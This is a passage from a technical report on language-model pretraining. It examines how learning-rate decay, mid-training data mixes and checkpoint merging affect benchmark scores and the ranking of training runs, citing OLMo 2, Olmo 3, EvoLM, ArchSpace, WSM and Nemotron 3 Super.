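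For the 2.4B model, better data added 14.6 points on GSM8K and 6.3 on MMLU but almost nothing on MATH. Both 2.4B runs had the same learning-rate decay, so it alone can't explain these differences. The two model sizes are not directly comparable, because the 2.4B runs started from an intermediate checkpoint and the 1.2B runs from the end of the stable phase.

In the 1.2B runs, better data during decay added about 8 points on C-Eval and 1.7 on MMLU, while doubling the fine-tuning changed no score by more than 0.7 points. The better-data model's gains on these two benchmarks therefore probably didn't come just from seeing more instruction data in total. The HumanEval gain was one question out of 164.

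In contrast, the GSM8K score fell by 2.4 points. Hu and colleagues don't explain the drop. With 1,319 questions, the standard error of such a difference is about 1.8 points, so the drop may be due to chance.

Extra fine-tuning may have achieved so little partly because the learning rate was already low. For the released models, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned at roughly the rate at which the decay had ended. If they did the same in this comparison, instruction data changed the weights less during fine-tuning than it would have earlier in the decay.

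Li, Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison between two versions of their 1.9-billion-parameter Index model, only one of which had instruction data in its decay mix. The version with instruction data averaged 64.9 over six benchmarks, compared with 50.6 for the other. Scores rose from 12.6 to 28.2 on GSM8K and from 42.0 to 65.2 on the harder ARC science questions. The researchers say the comparison measures how instruction data "inflates" benchmark scores. That word seems fair, since some of the data probably taught the model how exam questions work and how to answer them, so the 14-point average gain doesn't necessarily mean that the model knows much more about the world.

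### What decay did on OLMo 2's original data

Walsh and colleagues report scores before and after mid-training for four sizes of OLMo 2. The averages below cover ten benchmarks, including DROP, which tests reading comprehension and often requires arithmetic.

| Model | Average | MMLU | DROP | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 31.9 → 43.7 | 26.9 → 44.3 | 25.1 → 34.0 | 3.3 → 43.8 |
| 7B | 53.0 → 62.9 | 59.8 → 63.7 | 40.7 → 60.8 | 24.1 → 67.5 |
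| 13B | 58.9 → 68.3 | 63.4 → 67.5 | 49.6 → 70.7 | 37.3 → 75.1 |
| 32B | 66.3 → 73.3 | 72.9 → 74.9 | 57.2 → 74.3 | 56.2 → 78.8 |

These are large gains for a stage that took a small share of the compute. After training on 4 trillion tokens, the 1B model scored near chance on MMLU, and another 50 billion tokens of mid-training raised its score to 44.3%. GSM8K and DROP account for almost two-thirds of the rise in the 7B model's average. The final models above 1B are also averages of several mid-training runs that used the data in different orders, and this averaging usually improves scores a little.

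OLMo 2 used a cosine schedule for its main pretraining, so the learning rate had already fallen well below its peak before mid-training began, unlike in WSD. The team stopped the 7B run after 4 trillion tokens of a 5-trillion-token schedule, when the rate was about 19% of its peak. The 13B run completed its schedule, ending at 10%. Mid-training covered only the rest of the decay, so the table probably understates the combined gain from a complete decay and a change of data.

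To choose the data, Walsh and colleagues ran seven mid-training trials of 50 billion tokens each from the 7B checkpoint. One kept the original pretraining mix, so it shows what the falling learning rate did without better data. The GSM8K column uses a development set of 200 questions.

| Data during the decay | Multiple-choice average | Generative average | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 69.6 | 63.2 | 59.8 | 28.5 |
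| Original mix | 74.0 | 64.5 | 61.8 | 27.0 |
| Filtered web, code and reference texts | 75.2 | 63.8 | 63.1 | 28.5 |
| Filtered web and reference texts, plus mathematics | 75.7 | 69.7 | 62.3 | 52.0 |
| The same, plus instructions | 75.7 | 70.2 | 63.1 | 46.5 |

Learning-rate decay on the original data alone raised the multiple-choice average by 4.4 points, compared with 6.1 with the richest mix. It also produced 2.0 of the 3.3 points gained on MMLU, but only 1.3 of the 7.0 gained on generative tasks, in which the model writes out its answer. It produced none of the rise on GSM8K, where the score fell from 28.5 to 27.0 with the original data, a change well within the noise for 200 questions.

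No comparison run kept the learning rate constant, so the 4.4-point gain includes whatever another 50 billion tokens would have added anyway. This was probably little, since those tokens amount to only 1.25% more training.

A branch decayed on the old data would therefore have given a fairly good forecast of the multiple-choice scores of a model trained on the richest mix, but it would have shown none of the jump in mathematics.

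The team's much shorter trials of individual datasets, called microanneals, show how quickly the right data can change a score. In one, training on less than 0.6 billion tokens, about a third of them mathematics, raised GSM8K from 28.5 to 63.5 but MMLU by only 0.3. Two other microanneals used versions of TinyGSM, a set of synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K. The GSM8K score was 25.0 after training on solutions written as annotated code and 65.5 after training on the same material rewritten in ordinary language. Both runs lowered the learning rate to zero, but the second was about twice as long.

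### Higher rates, longer decays and larger models

Walsh and colleagues also tested whether a higher peak learning rate in pretraining leads to a larger improvement during decay. They trained 7B models at peak rates of 0.0003, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.0012. The higher rates gave a lower loss at first, but the lower rates eventually overtook them. For the two lowest rates, this took more than 200 billion tokens, so a shorter test would have given the wrong ranking.

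After 300 billion tokens, the team decayed the learning rate of all four models over another 50 billion. The models with higher rates had higher loss before the decay but improved more during it, "by exactly the amount that the pretraining is worse", and all four finished at about the same training loss. From the lowest rate to the highest, their average scores on nine multiple-choice tasks were 62.5, 63.9, 64.1 and 63.6.

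The river-valley model explains why decay recovered more after higher learning rates, but it also implies that runs at those rates had travelled further downstream and should have finished clearly ahead. Walsh and colleagues point out that their result contradicts the common belief that the total amount of learning rate is what counts, which Liu, Liu and colleagues' short runs had roughly supported.

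Doubling the length of the decay to 100 billion tokens raised the average scores of the three higher-rate models by 0.4 to 0.7 points. But it also meant training on 50 billion more tokens, a substantial addition for models that had seen only 300 billion, so the slower decay itself may not have helped.

The team repeated the comparison of learning rates after 2 trillion tokens, this time decaying the rate over 100 billion tokens of high-quality data. The models trained at 0.0003 and 0.0006 again scored almost the same, at 73.8 and 73.9. The model with the higher rate scored 2.8 points better on GSM8K, which might mean that it learned more from the new math data. Walsh and colleagues think this needs more study.

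The benefit of changing the data during the decay may also depend on model size. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported that adding the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the data for a final decay improved its 8-billion-parameter model's results on the corresponding validation sets by 24.0% and 6.4%. The effect on the 405-billion-parameter model was negligible, and Meta suggested that this model could already reason well enough without such specific examples. Meta also used decays to judge new datasets, lowering the learning rate of a half-trained 8B model to zero over 40 billion tokens, with the dataset under test making up 30% of the mix.

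OLMo 2 offers weak evidence of the same pattern, with GSM8K scores rising by 43.4 points for the 7B model and 22.6 for the 32B. But the 32B model started much higher, so it had less room to improve. OLMo 2's mathematics data also included the GSM8K training set and thousands of copies of its problems with the numbers changed. In both cases, practising for a particular test may help larger models less. By contrast, Tissue and colleagues found that decay itself reduces loss more in larger models.

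### Olmo 3 and matched baselines

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) kept the two-stage approach and added a third stage. The 7B and 32B models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then on 100 billion tokens of mid-training data, and finally on 50 or 100 billion tokens that taught them to handle long documents. The first stage again used a cosine schedule that ended at about a tenth of the peak learning rate.

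Olmo 3 isolates the effect of the data better than OLMo 2 does. Many OLMo 2 microanneals compared the finished run only with its starting checkpoint, so any gain combined the effects of the data and the learning-rate decay. Olmo 3 often added a baseline of the same length that used only web text. In one pair of 5-billion-token trials, synthetic reasoning data raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, while MMLU fell from 55.2 to 53.7. In a 10-billion-token pair, quiz questions made from Reddit posts raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8, while GSM8K fell from 22.4 to 21.2.

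Full-length trials of 100 billion tokens gave the same picture with much larger differences.

| Data mix | Mathematics | Code | Science multiple choice | Other multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web, questions and instructions | 27.5 | 11.9 | 66.3 | 78.1 |
| Web, mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 62.5 | 69.6 |
| Final mix | 57.3 | 31.2 | 66.4 | 77.4 |

The choice of mix changed the mathematics score by 33 points and the science score by 4. Forecasting the finished model's mathematical ability therefore requires knowing the planned mix, even with a perfect estimate of the effect of decay alone.

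The Olmo 3 team also found that benchmark material had leaked into several mid-training sources, which is a reason to be careful with some of the earlier gains. Flan, an instruction dataset that OLMo 2 also used, was among the worst affected. When the team removed the overlapping text, scores on DROP and some other benchmarks fell substantially. The removed text included more than 60,000 DROP training examples, so the lower scores may partly reflect the loss of legitimate training data. The OLMo 2 team had filtered its copy of Flan, but the Olmo 3 team started from the same version and still found overlaps, so leaked text could account for part of OLMo 2 7B's 20-point gain on DROP. GSM8K had also leaked into the Olmo 3 data, but the model scored higher on it after the overlapping text was removed.

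### Four runs that would separate the causes

A complete test needs four branches from one undecayed checkpoint, each trained for the same number of tokens and tested on the same material. Two continue on the old data and two switch to the new data. Within each pair, one keeps the learning rate constant and the other lowers it to zero. The invented example from the start of the report had only the new-data pair, and the old-data pair completes it:

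| Invented scores after the final stretch | Constant rate | Falling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 41% | 45% |
| New data | 45% | 52% |

Decay adds 4 points on the old data and 7 on the new. Likewise, the new data adds 4 points at a constant rate and 7 during decay. The remaining 3 points appear only when both changes happen together, and there is no correct way to divide them between the two causes. In general, this extra effect is

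(new data, falling − new data, constant) − (old data, falling − old data, constant)

If it is close to zero, developers can measure the two effects separately and add them up.

OLMo 2 includes both falling-rate runs. Its data and checkpoints are public, so another team could add the two constant-rate runs using about 100 billion tokens, or 2.5% of the 7B model's pretraining. Starting all four runs from an earlier checkpoint would be better, because the rate had already fallen by four-fifths when mid-training began. Li, Zhang and colleagues tested cosine and WSD schedules, each with and without more curated data near the end, but both schedules lower the rate.

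*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) is the closest published work on how better data and a lower learning rate interact. It reports more than 250 runs. Its main model has 630 million parameters and trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on another 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or about 48% were mathematics. The experiments varied when the mathematics was introduced and whether the learning rate stayed constant or fell. Every run included the mathematics, so the paper has no comparison of constant and falling rates on the old data alone. Its main measure is loss on mathematical text.

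The best arrangement of the data depended on whether the learning rate was constant or falling. At a constant rate, the loss was lowest when all the mathematics data came at the end, unmixed with other data. When the rate fell throughout the 21 billion tokens, starting the mathematics earlier and mixing it with web text worked better. By the end of a long decay, the steps are too small for the model to make good use of new data. This is strong evidence that the effects of better data and a lower learning rate don't simply add up.

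It also casts some doubt on the habit of adding new data and starting the decay at the same time. Compared with a constant rate, starting the decay when the mathematics data was added lowered the final loss for the 630-million-parameter model but raised it in all three main settings for a mixture-of-experts model. In all 19 sweeps of the decay length, keeping the rate high for a while after adding the new data worked best. When the share of mathematics stayed fixed after it was added, the best decay covered the last 40% of the remaining training for the 630-million-parameter model and the last 20% for the mixture-of-experts model.

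LLM-jp-4's second phase followed a similar order, and some developers separate the stages completely. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), the learning rate at the end of pretraining is too low for learning new data, so mid-training has to raise it again. Raising it too far damages general abilities, even when the mix includes some of the old data. When the stages are separated this way, the learning rate has already decayed before mid-training starts, so a rise in scores while the rate is going back up is much more likely to come from the data than from annealing.

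## EvoLM and ArchSpace: low readings and reversed rankings before decay

A checkpoint from before the decay usually understates how good the finished model will be. It can still rank models correctly, because the ranking can change only if decay lowers some runs' loss more than others'. Choosing between models therefore requires knowing only how much their gains differ, but predicting how good one model will be requires knowing the size of its gain.

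### Checkpoints compared with complete runs

For *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 models with up to 4 billion parameters and used only completed runs in their main experiments. To check whether unfinished runs would have done as well, they saved checkpoints at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens from a 160-billion-token run of their 1-billion-parameter model. They compared these with separate models trained to completion on 20 or 40 billion tokens. Every run used a cosine schedule that ended at 10% of the peak learning rate.

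The table gives average accuracy on six standard tests, including HellaSwag, and results on the two easiest levels of MATH. Before the MATH test, each model went through supervised fine-tuning on 100,000 mathematics questions with answers. A MATH problem counts as solved if at least one of 16 attempts is correct.

| Model | Six-test average | MATH Level 1 | MATH Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20B tokens, checkpoint of longer run | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
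| 20B tokens, complete run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 40B tokens, checkpoint of longer run | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |
| 40B tokens, complete run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |

On the six tests, the checkpoints scored only 0.3 to 0.4 points below the complete runs, about a tenth of what complete runs gained from doubling the tokens. On MATH, however, the 40-billion-token checkpoint solved about half as many Level 1 problems as the complete run. Math problems take several steps, so slightly lower reliability at each step could have produced a gap this large.

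Level 1 has 437 test problems and Level 2 has 894. The gaps at 40 billion tokens are about four times their standard errors, but the Level 2 gap at 20 billion tokens is only 1.5 times its standard error. With a single attempt per problem, every model scored below 4%, which is too low for a useful comparison.

The checkpoints' trend is more misleading than their low scores. From 20 to 40 billion tokens, MATH scores stayed about the same for the complete runs but fell for the checkpoints from the long run. Someone who saw only the long run might have concluded that the extra training had made the model worse at mathematics.

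These cosine checkpoints were almost undecayed. Warmup took the first tenth of the run, or 16 billion tokens, so the learning rate was practically at its peak at 20 billion tokens and at 94% of its peak at 40 billion. By the 40-billion-token checkpoint, the sum of the learning rates was about 45% larger than in the complete 40-billion-token run. In the river-valley picture, this checkpoint had probably travelled further downstream than the complete run, but it scored lower.

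However, the experiment doesn't isolate the gain due to decay. Qi and colleagues attribute the gap to both the missing decay and data repetition, which also differed between the checkpoints and the complete runs, but they don't separate the two effects. Their settings list a single pass through the data, so it is unclear how much repetition there was. Warmup also differed, taking up four-fifths of the 20-billion-token checkpoint's training and a tenth of the complete run's.

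A low reading taken partway through one model's run can produce a wrong ranking if its rival has already finished. *No Train No Gain* (2023), which re-examines methods for training language models faster, describes how this can happen. Suppose a baseline and a new method reach the same score after the same number of steps, but the new method's steps take 20% less time. Researchers who test both when the new method finishes will be testing the baseline 80% of the way through its run. If the baseline uses WSD with a 20% decay, its learning rate will still be at the peak. A baseline with a schedule short enough to finish by then might have scored as well as the new method.

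### ArchSpace: the leader before decay finished last

In ArchSpace, the ranking reversed even though both sides of each comparison were at the same stage. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, describe a public platform for testing changes to model architecture. As a baseline for others to use, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3.5 architecture 11 times, each on about 150 billion tokens and with a different combination of peak learning rate and batch size. The WSD schedule decayed the learning rate to 10% of its peak over the last 20% of steps.

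Before the decay, runs with higher peak learning rates had higher losses at every batch size. Of the 11 runs, the one with a peak of 0.0008 and batches of about 4 million tokens ranked first, and the one with a peak of 0.003 and the same batch size ranked eighth. The decay lowered the losses by 0.09 to 0.18, generally more at higher peak rates, and moved the 0.003 run to first place and the 0.0008 run to last.

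The table ranks the six runs with 4-million-token batches among themselves.

| Peak learning rate | Rank before decay | Final rank | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 1 | 6 | 2.5120 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 5 | 2.5055 |
| 0.002 | 3 | 2 | 2.4933 |
| 0.003 | 4 | 1 | 2.4878 |
| 0.004 | 5 | 3 | 2.4941 |
| 0.005 | 6 | 4 | 2.4969 |

These six runs form 15 pairs, and the decay reversed the order of 10 of them. A developer who chose the best run at the end of the stable phase would have got a final loss 0.024 above the lowest. The scaling law that Wang, Zhu and colleagues had fitted to shorter runs also predicted a best learning rate of about 0.0008, so it would have seemed to confirm the wrong choice. Stopping every run before the decay would have saved only a fifth of the training compute.

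The river-valley model explains the reversal. The 0.003 run had travelled further downstream than the 0.0008 run, but its larger bounces hid that progress until the decay.

The results only roughly fit the simplest version of the model. The highest peak rate was about six times the lowest, but the largest drop was only twice the smallest. Part of the drop must therefore come from something that doesn't grow in proportion to the rate, such as ordinary progress over the last 30 billion tokens. The runs at 0.004 and 0.005 also finished behind the one at 0.003. Every decay stopped at a tenth of its peak rate, so these two runs ended at higher rates and may have kept more noise.

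This reversal was in loss and barely showed in benchmark scores. The run with the lowest loss averaged 27.9 and the run with the highest averaged 27.1, and the multiple-choice scores were close to what guessing would give. On each of seven other measures, the best run was one of two close competitors with slightly higher loss. The experiment is good evidence that decay can reverse a ranking by loss, but it doesn't show that decay would also reverse a ranking by ability.

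Decay can also erase a ranking without reversing it. In OLMo 2's test of four peak learning rates, the models differed in training loss before the decay but were about equal after it. After their own result, Wang and colleagues made it a platform rule to compare runs only once their schedules are complete.

### Optimizers trade places during decay

Optimizers can change rank even when researchers tune each one carefully. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) compared AdamW with ten alternatives on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. They found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross during decay, sometimes more than once. Changing a single setting, such as weight decay strength, could also make a run improve faster at first but level off sooner. They recommend judging optimizers only by their final checkpoints. *No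 Train No Gain* had already reported such rank changes in smaller models from the BERT and T5 families.

Wen, Hall and colleagues don't count how often the order changed, but the real differences between optimizers are small enough to make such changes plausible. After tuning, AdamW needed about 1.4 times as many tokens as the best alternatives to reach the same loss at 0.1 billion parameters, and only 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion. In the worked example for Tissue and colleagues' formula, 10% more training at a constant rate lowers the loss by about 0.006, while the decay lowers it by 0.065. An optimizer with a real 10% advantage could therefore look no better than AdamW before the decay if it left about a tenth more noise.

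Some rankings reverse for reasons unrelated to decay. Dadsetan, Rosati and Rudzicz (2026), in *ZEMA*, compared a new optimizer, ZEMA, with AdamW on a 162-million-parameter model. After 0.26 billion tokens, AdamW's perplexity was 21.5 lower. ZEMA's perplexity fell below AdamW's at about 1.1 billion tokens, a third of the way through training, and was 0.61 lower at the end. They present the reversal as a difference in early speed and don't attribute it to the learning rate.

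The best peak learning rate can also depend on the length of the run. In *Anytime Training with Schedule-Free Spectral Optimization* (2026), it was 0.008 for a 125-million-parameter model trained for up to four times the Chinchilla-optimal number of tokens, but 0.004 at eight times. Decaying the learning rate for every candidate early in training would remove the error caused by noise, but the candidate that did best might still be wrong for a much longer run.

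### Warmup lengths mostly keep their order

There is good evidence that decay often leaves a ranking unchanged. Topollai and Choromanska (2026), in *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, studied how long warmup should last. They trained a 100-million-parameter model at six peak learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.007, with five warmup lengths at each. They started branches at five points between steps 8,000 and 128,000, each lowering the learning rate linearly to zero over 5,000 steps. They compared the ranking of the warmup lengths before and after the decay at each peak rate.

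The warmup that was best before the decay was also best after it in 22 of the 30 combinations of peak rate and starting point, including five of the six at step 128,000. Across all starting points, the decay preserved the order of 202 of 223 pairs, or 91%. Choosing a warmup before the decay raised the final loss by at most 0.009, and by less than 0.002 on average at every starting point. In ArchSpace, choosing the peak rate before the decay raised the final loss by 0.024.

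Where decay did change which warmup was best, the best warmup became longer, mostly at higher peak learning rates. Their analysis of sampling noise suggests a possible reason. In a simple model with one steep and one gentle direction, large early steps leak error into the gentle direction, where it fades slowly. A longer warmup prevents some of that leakage but reduces error in the steep direction more slowly. If the learning rate then decays on a branch, the leftover error in the steep direction disappears quickly, while the advantage in the gentle direction remains.

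The ranking of two warmups could also change while the learning rate was constant, well after both warmups had ended. Topollai and Choromanska used one random seed and one model size for the decay test, so the 91% figure is unlikely to hold generally. But the contrast with ArchSpace makes sense, because decay should remove about the same amount of noise from runs that share a peak learning rate and batch size.

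### When the order should survive

Suppose run A has a lower loss than run B just before the decay. B overtakes A if

B's drop − A's drop > B's loss before decay − A's loss before decay

The right-hand side is A's measured lead during the stable phase. The left-hand side depends mostly on how much more noise B has than A.

In the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model measured by Liu, Liu and colleagues, each 0.0001 of learning rate added about 0.011 to the loss. By that figure, a run at 0.0006 has about 0.033 more loss from noise than one at 0.0003. If the higher-rate run is 0.02 behind before the decay, it should finish about 0.013 ahead, but if it is 0.05 behind, it should still finish about 0.017 behind. Two runs at the same rate have the same amount of noise, so a lead of 0.02 should survive the decay.

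Runs with equal learning rates can still carry different amounts of extra loss from gradient noise if their batch sizes differ. Doubling the batch size halves the variance of the noise, so under plain stochastic gradient descent the extra loss depends on the learning rate divided by the batch size. AdamW and Muon, the optimizer that ArchSpace used for most weights, rescale their steps and don't follow this relationship exactly. Architecture can matter too, because noise can raise the loss along more directions in a network whose loss surface has more steep ones. Two architectures trained at the same rate could therefore respond differently to decay, though neither ArchSpace nor the warmup study tests this directly.

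Von Rütte and colleagues found that annealing lowered the loss by a nearly constant percentage, which would leave any ranking intact, but their result held within one training recipe. In ArchSpace, where the peak learning rate varied, annealing lowered the loss by anywhere from about 3.5% to nearly 7%.

A ranking of undecayed runs is therefore most trustworthy when the runs share a peak rate, batch size and optimizer, will go through the same decay on the same data, and differ in loss by more than a few thousandths. It is least trustworthy for choosing the peak rate or the optimizer, because the noise differs between candidates. A developer who can't decay every candidate could decay the apparent leader and the best run with a higher peak rate than the leader's, since that run is the most likely to be underrated.

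### Reading a public series of checkpoints

Several open projects, including OLMo and SmolLM3, publish checkpoints from throughout training, and researchers use them to study how abilities develop. EvoLM shows that a checkpoint taken 20 billion tokens into a long run is not a substitute for a model whose whole training run is 20 billion tokens. The Chinchilla tests had already shown this for loss.

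On a cosine schedule, the learning rate also falls between checkpoints, so crediting all of an improvement to the extra tokens overestimates the effect of more data. Checkpoints from the stable phase of a WSD run share one learning rate, so they show the effect of further training more accurately. A curve that continues from them to the final, decayed checkpoint bends sharply at the end because of the schedule.

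*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes a trend that is hard to interpret for this reason. Models fine-tuned from later checkpoints forgot more of their general abilities. Longer pretraining or the lower learning rate could have caused this. One suspected link was sharpness, a measure of how sensitive a model's outputs are to small changes in its weights. To test whether decay affects sharpness, the study continued training SmolLM3 from a public checkpoint for 2,000 steps, once at a constant rate and once with a decay over the second half.

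This is the right kind of comparison, because both branches start from the same weights and process the same number of tokens. But the result is largely inconclusive, because the study had to use different training data from the original run and, according to the study, 2,000 steps were probably too few to track sharpness reliably. Even this short test took more than 50 hours on four GPUs.

### Abilities that seem to appear late

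The same problem affects claims that an ability emerged suddenly near the end of training. LLM-jp-4's scores rose rapidly in each of its three Phase 1 branches, and when they rose depended on when the team lowered the learning rate. Someone who saw only the first branch might have dated the improvement to about 2 trillion tokens, and someone who saw only the last to more than 6 trillion.

The most direct check is to decay a branch from much earlier in the run. If a branch from the halfway point can already do the task, the ability didn't depend on the second half of training, and it didn't show in the main run's checkpoints because they hadn't been decayed. If the branch fails despite a long enough decay, the ability needed either later training or later data. Repeating the final stretch at a constant learning rate would then show whether it also needed the decay. The branch should use the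 data mix from the point where it starts, since the final mix could teach the ability directly.

Sudden gains can also happen at a constant learning rate, as the Index model's jump on MMLU did. A late jump is therefore a reason to check the schedule, but it doesn't by itself show that decay was the cause.

More sensitive scoring can also show whether the jump was sudden. In EvoLM, the complete 40-billion-token model solved 13 of the 437 Level 1 problems with one attempt each, and the checkpoint solved 6. With 16 attempts per problem, they solved about 78 and 41. A model that almost always fails on its first attempt may still succeed fairly often when given more attempts, and testing several earlier checkpoints this way would show whether that success rate was already rising before the decay began.

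## Nemotron 3 Super: merging checkpoints to estimate the decayed model

Checkpoint merging estimates a decayed model without training a branch. It averages the weights of several checkpoints already saved from the main run, and the merged model often scores about as well as a decayed one. *Nemotron 3 Super* (Nvidia, 2026) describes using it to follow a run of 25 trillion tokens.

### Why an average imitates decay

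Suppose a run at a constant learning rate saves four checkpoints, θ₀ to θ₃. Let d₁ be the change in the weights between θ₀ and θ₁, d₂ the change between θ₁ and θ₂, and d₃ the change between θ₂ and θ₃. Three of the four checkpoints include d₁, two include d₂ and only the newest includes d₃, so

(θ₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃)/4 = θ₀ + ¾d₁ + ½d₂ + ¼d₃

Averaging the checkpoints shrinks later parameter changes more than earlier ones. A linear learning-rate decay starting at θ₀, the oldest checkpoint, would do the same, so the average approximates the effect of that decay.

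Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *WSM*, turned this into a general rule. WSM stands for "warmup-stable and merge", a schedule with no decay phase. The developer picks a decay curve and reads off the share of each change to keep, from w₁ for the earliest to w_k for the latest. The checkpoints then get these weights:

- oldest checkpoint: 1 − w₁
- checkpoint j, between the oldest and the newest: w_j − w_(j+1)
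- newest checkpoint: w_k

| Decay to imitate | Share kept of d₁, d₂, d₃ | Checkpoint weights, oldest to newest |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 75%, 50%, 25% | 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% |
| One-minus-square-root | 50%, 29%, 13% | 50%, 21%, 16%, 13% |

Imitating the one-minus-square-root decay means giving half of the total weight to the oldest checkpoint, because that decay cuts the learning rate so steeply at the start that even d₁ counts only half. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) uses the name differently, for weights that it describes as favouring the newest checkpoints. A.X K2 is a mixture-of-experts model, and its developers used these weights to merge its last six checkpoints into the released base model.

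The one-dimensional valley from earlier shows roughly how much noise averaging can remove. At a learning rate of 0.1, the bouncing weight adds 0.026 to the loss. Averaging ten checkpoints, far enough apart for their positions to be unrelated, cuts this excess to 0.0026, which is close to what a long stretch of training at a rate of 0.01 would give. *MaP* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) derives the same factor for the noise in a real network's weights, also assuming independent errors. But noise along gentle slopes fades slowly, so neighbouring checkpoints share some of it and averaging removes less.

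Averaging also loses some progress, because older checkpoints are from earlier in training. The mean of evenly spaced checkpoints lies halfway along the stretch they cover, but a linear decay over the same stretch would get no further.

### From small models to ByteDance's

Hägele and colleagues tested averaging on their 210-million-parameter model. Averages over at most 2,500 steps (about 256 million tokens) worked best. Their loss was much lower than that of the constant-rate run, but still higher than with a real decay. The same gap appeared in models of 33 to 360 million parameters, each tested at three run lengths.

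Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, got a closer match on a model with 245 million non-embedding parameters, which they were training to handle sequences of 32,000 tokens. In 25 combinations of training lengths, they compared a linear decay with the mean of the last four checkpoints from a constant-rate run on the same data. The merged checkpoints came very close to the decayed models in perplexity, while the individual constant-rate checkpoints had higher and noisier perplexity. The decayed runs started from the learning rate at which an earlier decay had ended. If the constant-rate runs stayed at that rate, merging probably had less noise to remove than it would in an ordinary stable phase.

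ByteDance tried merging at a much larger scale. In *Model Merging in Pre-training of Large Language Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained dense models with up to 70 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts models with up to 200 billion. The table compares some of their stable-phase checkpoints with merges.

| Model | Benchmark | Before merging | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 13B (1.3B active) | HumanEval | 31.1 | 36.6 |
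| Mixture of experts, 100B (10B active) | HumanEval | 54.3 | 61.6 |
| Dense, 70B | HumanEval | 50.6 | 57.9 |
| Dense, 70B | GSM8K | 85.9 | 91.3 |

A gain of 7.3 points on HumanEval is only 12 questions, but it is unlikely to be luck because three models improved and GSM8K scores also rose. The merges used no new data, so this is good evidence that decay works partly by revealing what the model had already learned.

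To compare merging with decay itself, Li, Ma and colleagues split the 13-billion-parameter run in two after 1.4 trillion tokens. One copy kept a constant learning rate and the other decayed it, each for 250 billion tokens. Merges from the constant-rate copy scored well above the decaying copy at first and about the same later. The later tie is more useful than the early lead, which means little because the decaying copy had not finished lowering its rate, while each merge already imitated a complete decay.

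Merging can also make a model worse. After 204 billion tokens, merges of checkpoints 16 or 32 billion tokens apart scored below the unmerged model, probably because the oldest checkpoints were saved while the weights were still changing fast. The problem faded as training went on. Li, Ma and colleagues settled on about ten checkpoints per merge, spaced 8 billion tokens apart for the 13-billion-parameter model and 80 billion apart for the 100-billion-parameter one. They didn't test how the learning rate affects merging.

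### WSM against real decays

Tian and colleagues worked with Ling-mini, a mixture-of-experts model from Ant Group with 16.3 billion parameters, 1.4 billion of them active. They trained it on 10.2 trillion tokens at a constant learning rate, then trained two branches from it, each on another 400 billion tokens of high-quality data. One branch decayed the rate, and the other kept it constant and merged its checkpoints.

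| Final model | Benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Real decay, one-minus-square-root | 62.67 |
| Merge, equal weights | 63.95 |
| Merge, one-minus-square-root weights | 64.06 |
| Merge, exponential weights favouring recent checkpoints | 63.01 |

Merging beats decay by up to 1.4 points on these numbers. But the scores come from whichever checkpoint had the best average, and Tian and colleagues had more merges than decayed checkpoints to choose from because they tried several window lengths. That could explain part of the lead.

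The merged model also had a slightly higher loss than the decayed one, 0.697 against 0.675. This helps to explain why Hägele and colleagues, who judged averaging by loss, found that it fell short, while ByteDance, which judged it by benchmarks, found a tie. It also means that a merge is not quite the same model as the decayed one, even when the two have similar scores. Tian and colleagues interpret the higher loss with better scores as a sign of better generalisation, but they don't test that explanation separately.

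Another Nemotron 3 Super experiment is more relevant to estimating a model's progress. It compared real decays of 100 billion tokens, started at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 trillion tokens, with simple averages of four checkpoints, each average spanning 100 billion tokens. The merged scores stayed close to the decayed ones throughout, with little or no lead, as one would want from an estimate.

The number of checkpoints mattered less than the length of the window. Within an 80-billion-token window, merges of two, four, eight and sixteen checkpoints averaged 62.8, 63.4, 63.8 and 63.6. Merging checkpoints from a decay, or decaying a merged model, gave no further improvement, possibly because merging and decay mainly remove the same noise.

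Merging has since become part of several training methods. *Anytime Pretraining* (Meterez, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a well-tuned cosine schedule on models of 150 and 300 million parameters, in runs up to 32 times the Chinchilla-optimal length. The paper concludes that weight averaging with a constant or slowly falling learning rate is a practical alternative when the length of a run is unknown. *MergeMix* (2026) uses merges to simulate decay during training, then combines the top 16 checkpoints into the final model.

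### Nvidia's 25-trillion-token run

Nemotron 3 Super has 120.6 billion parameters, of which 12.7 billion are active for each token. Nvidia raised the learning rate to 0.00045 over the first 200 billion training tokens and held it there until 20 trillion tokens. It then lowered the rate to a hundredth of that peak over the last 5 trillion tokens, using a one-minus-square-root decay.

The run saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps, or about 25 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, Nvidia could build three merges, covering the last 125, 250 and 500 billion tokens (roughly 5, 10 and 20 checkpoints), with weights that imitated a one-minus-square-root decay. It tested them on 12 benchmarks:

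- knowledge and language: MMLU, the harder MMLU-Pro, ARC-Challenge, RACE, HellaSwag and WinoGrande
- mathematics: GSM8K and MATH-500
- Python programming: HumanEval, MBPP, and an extended version of each

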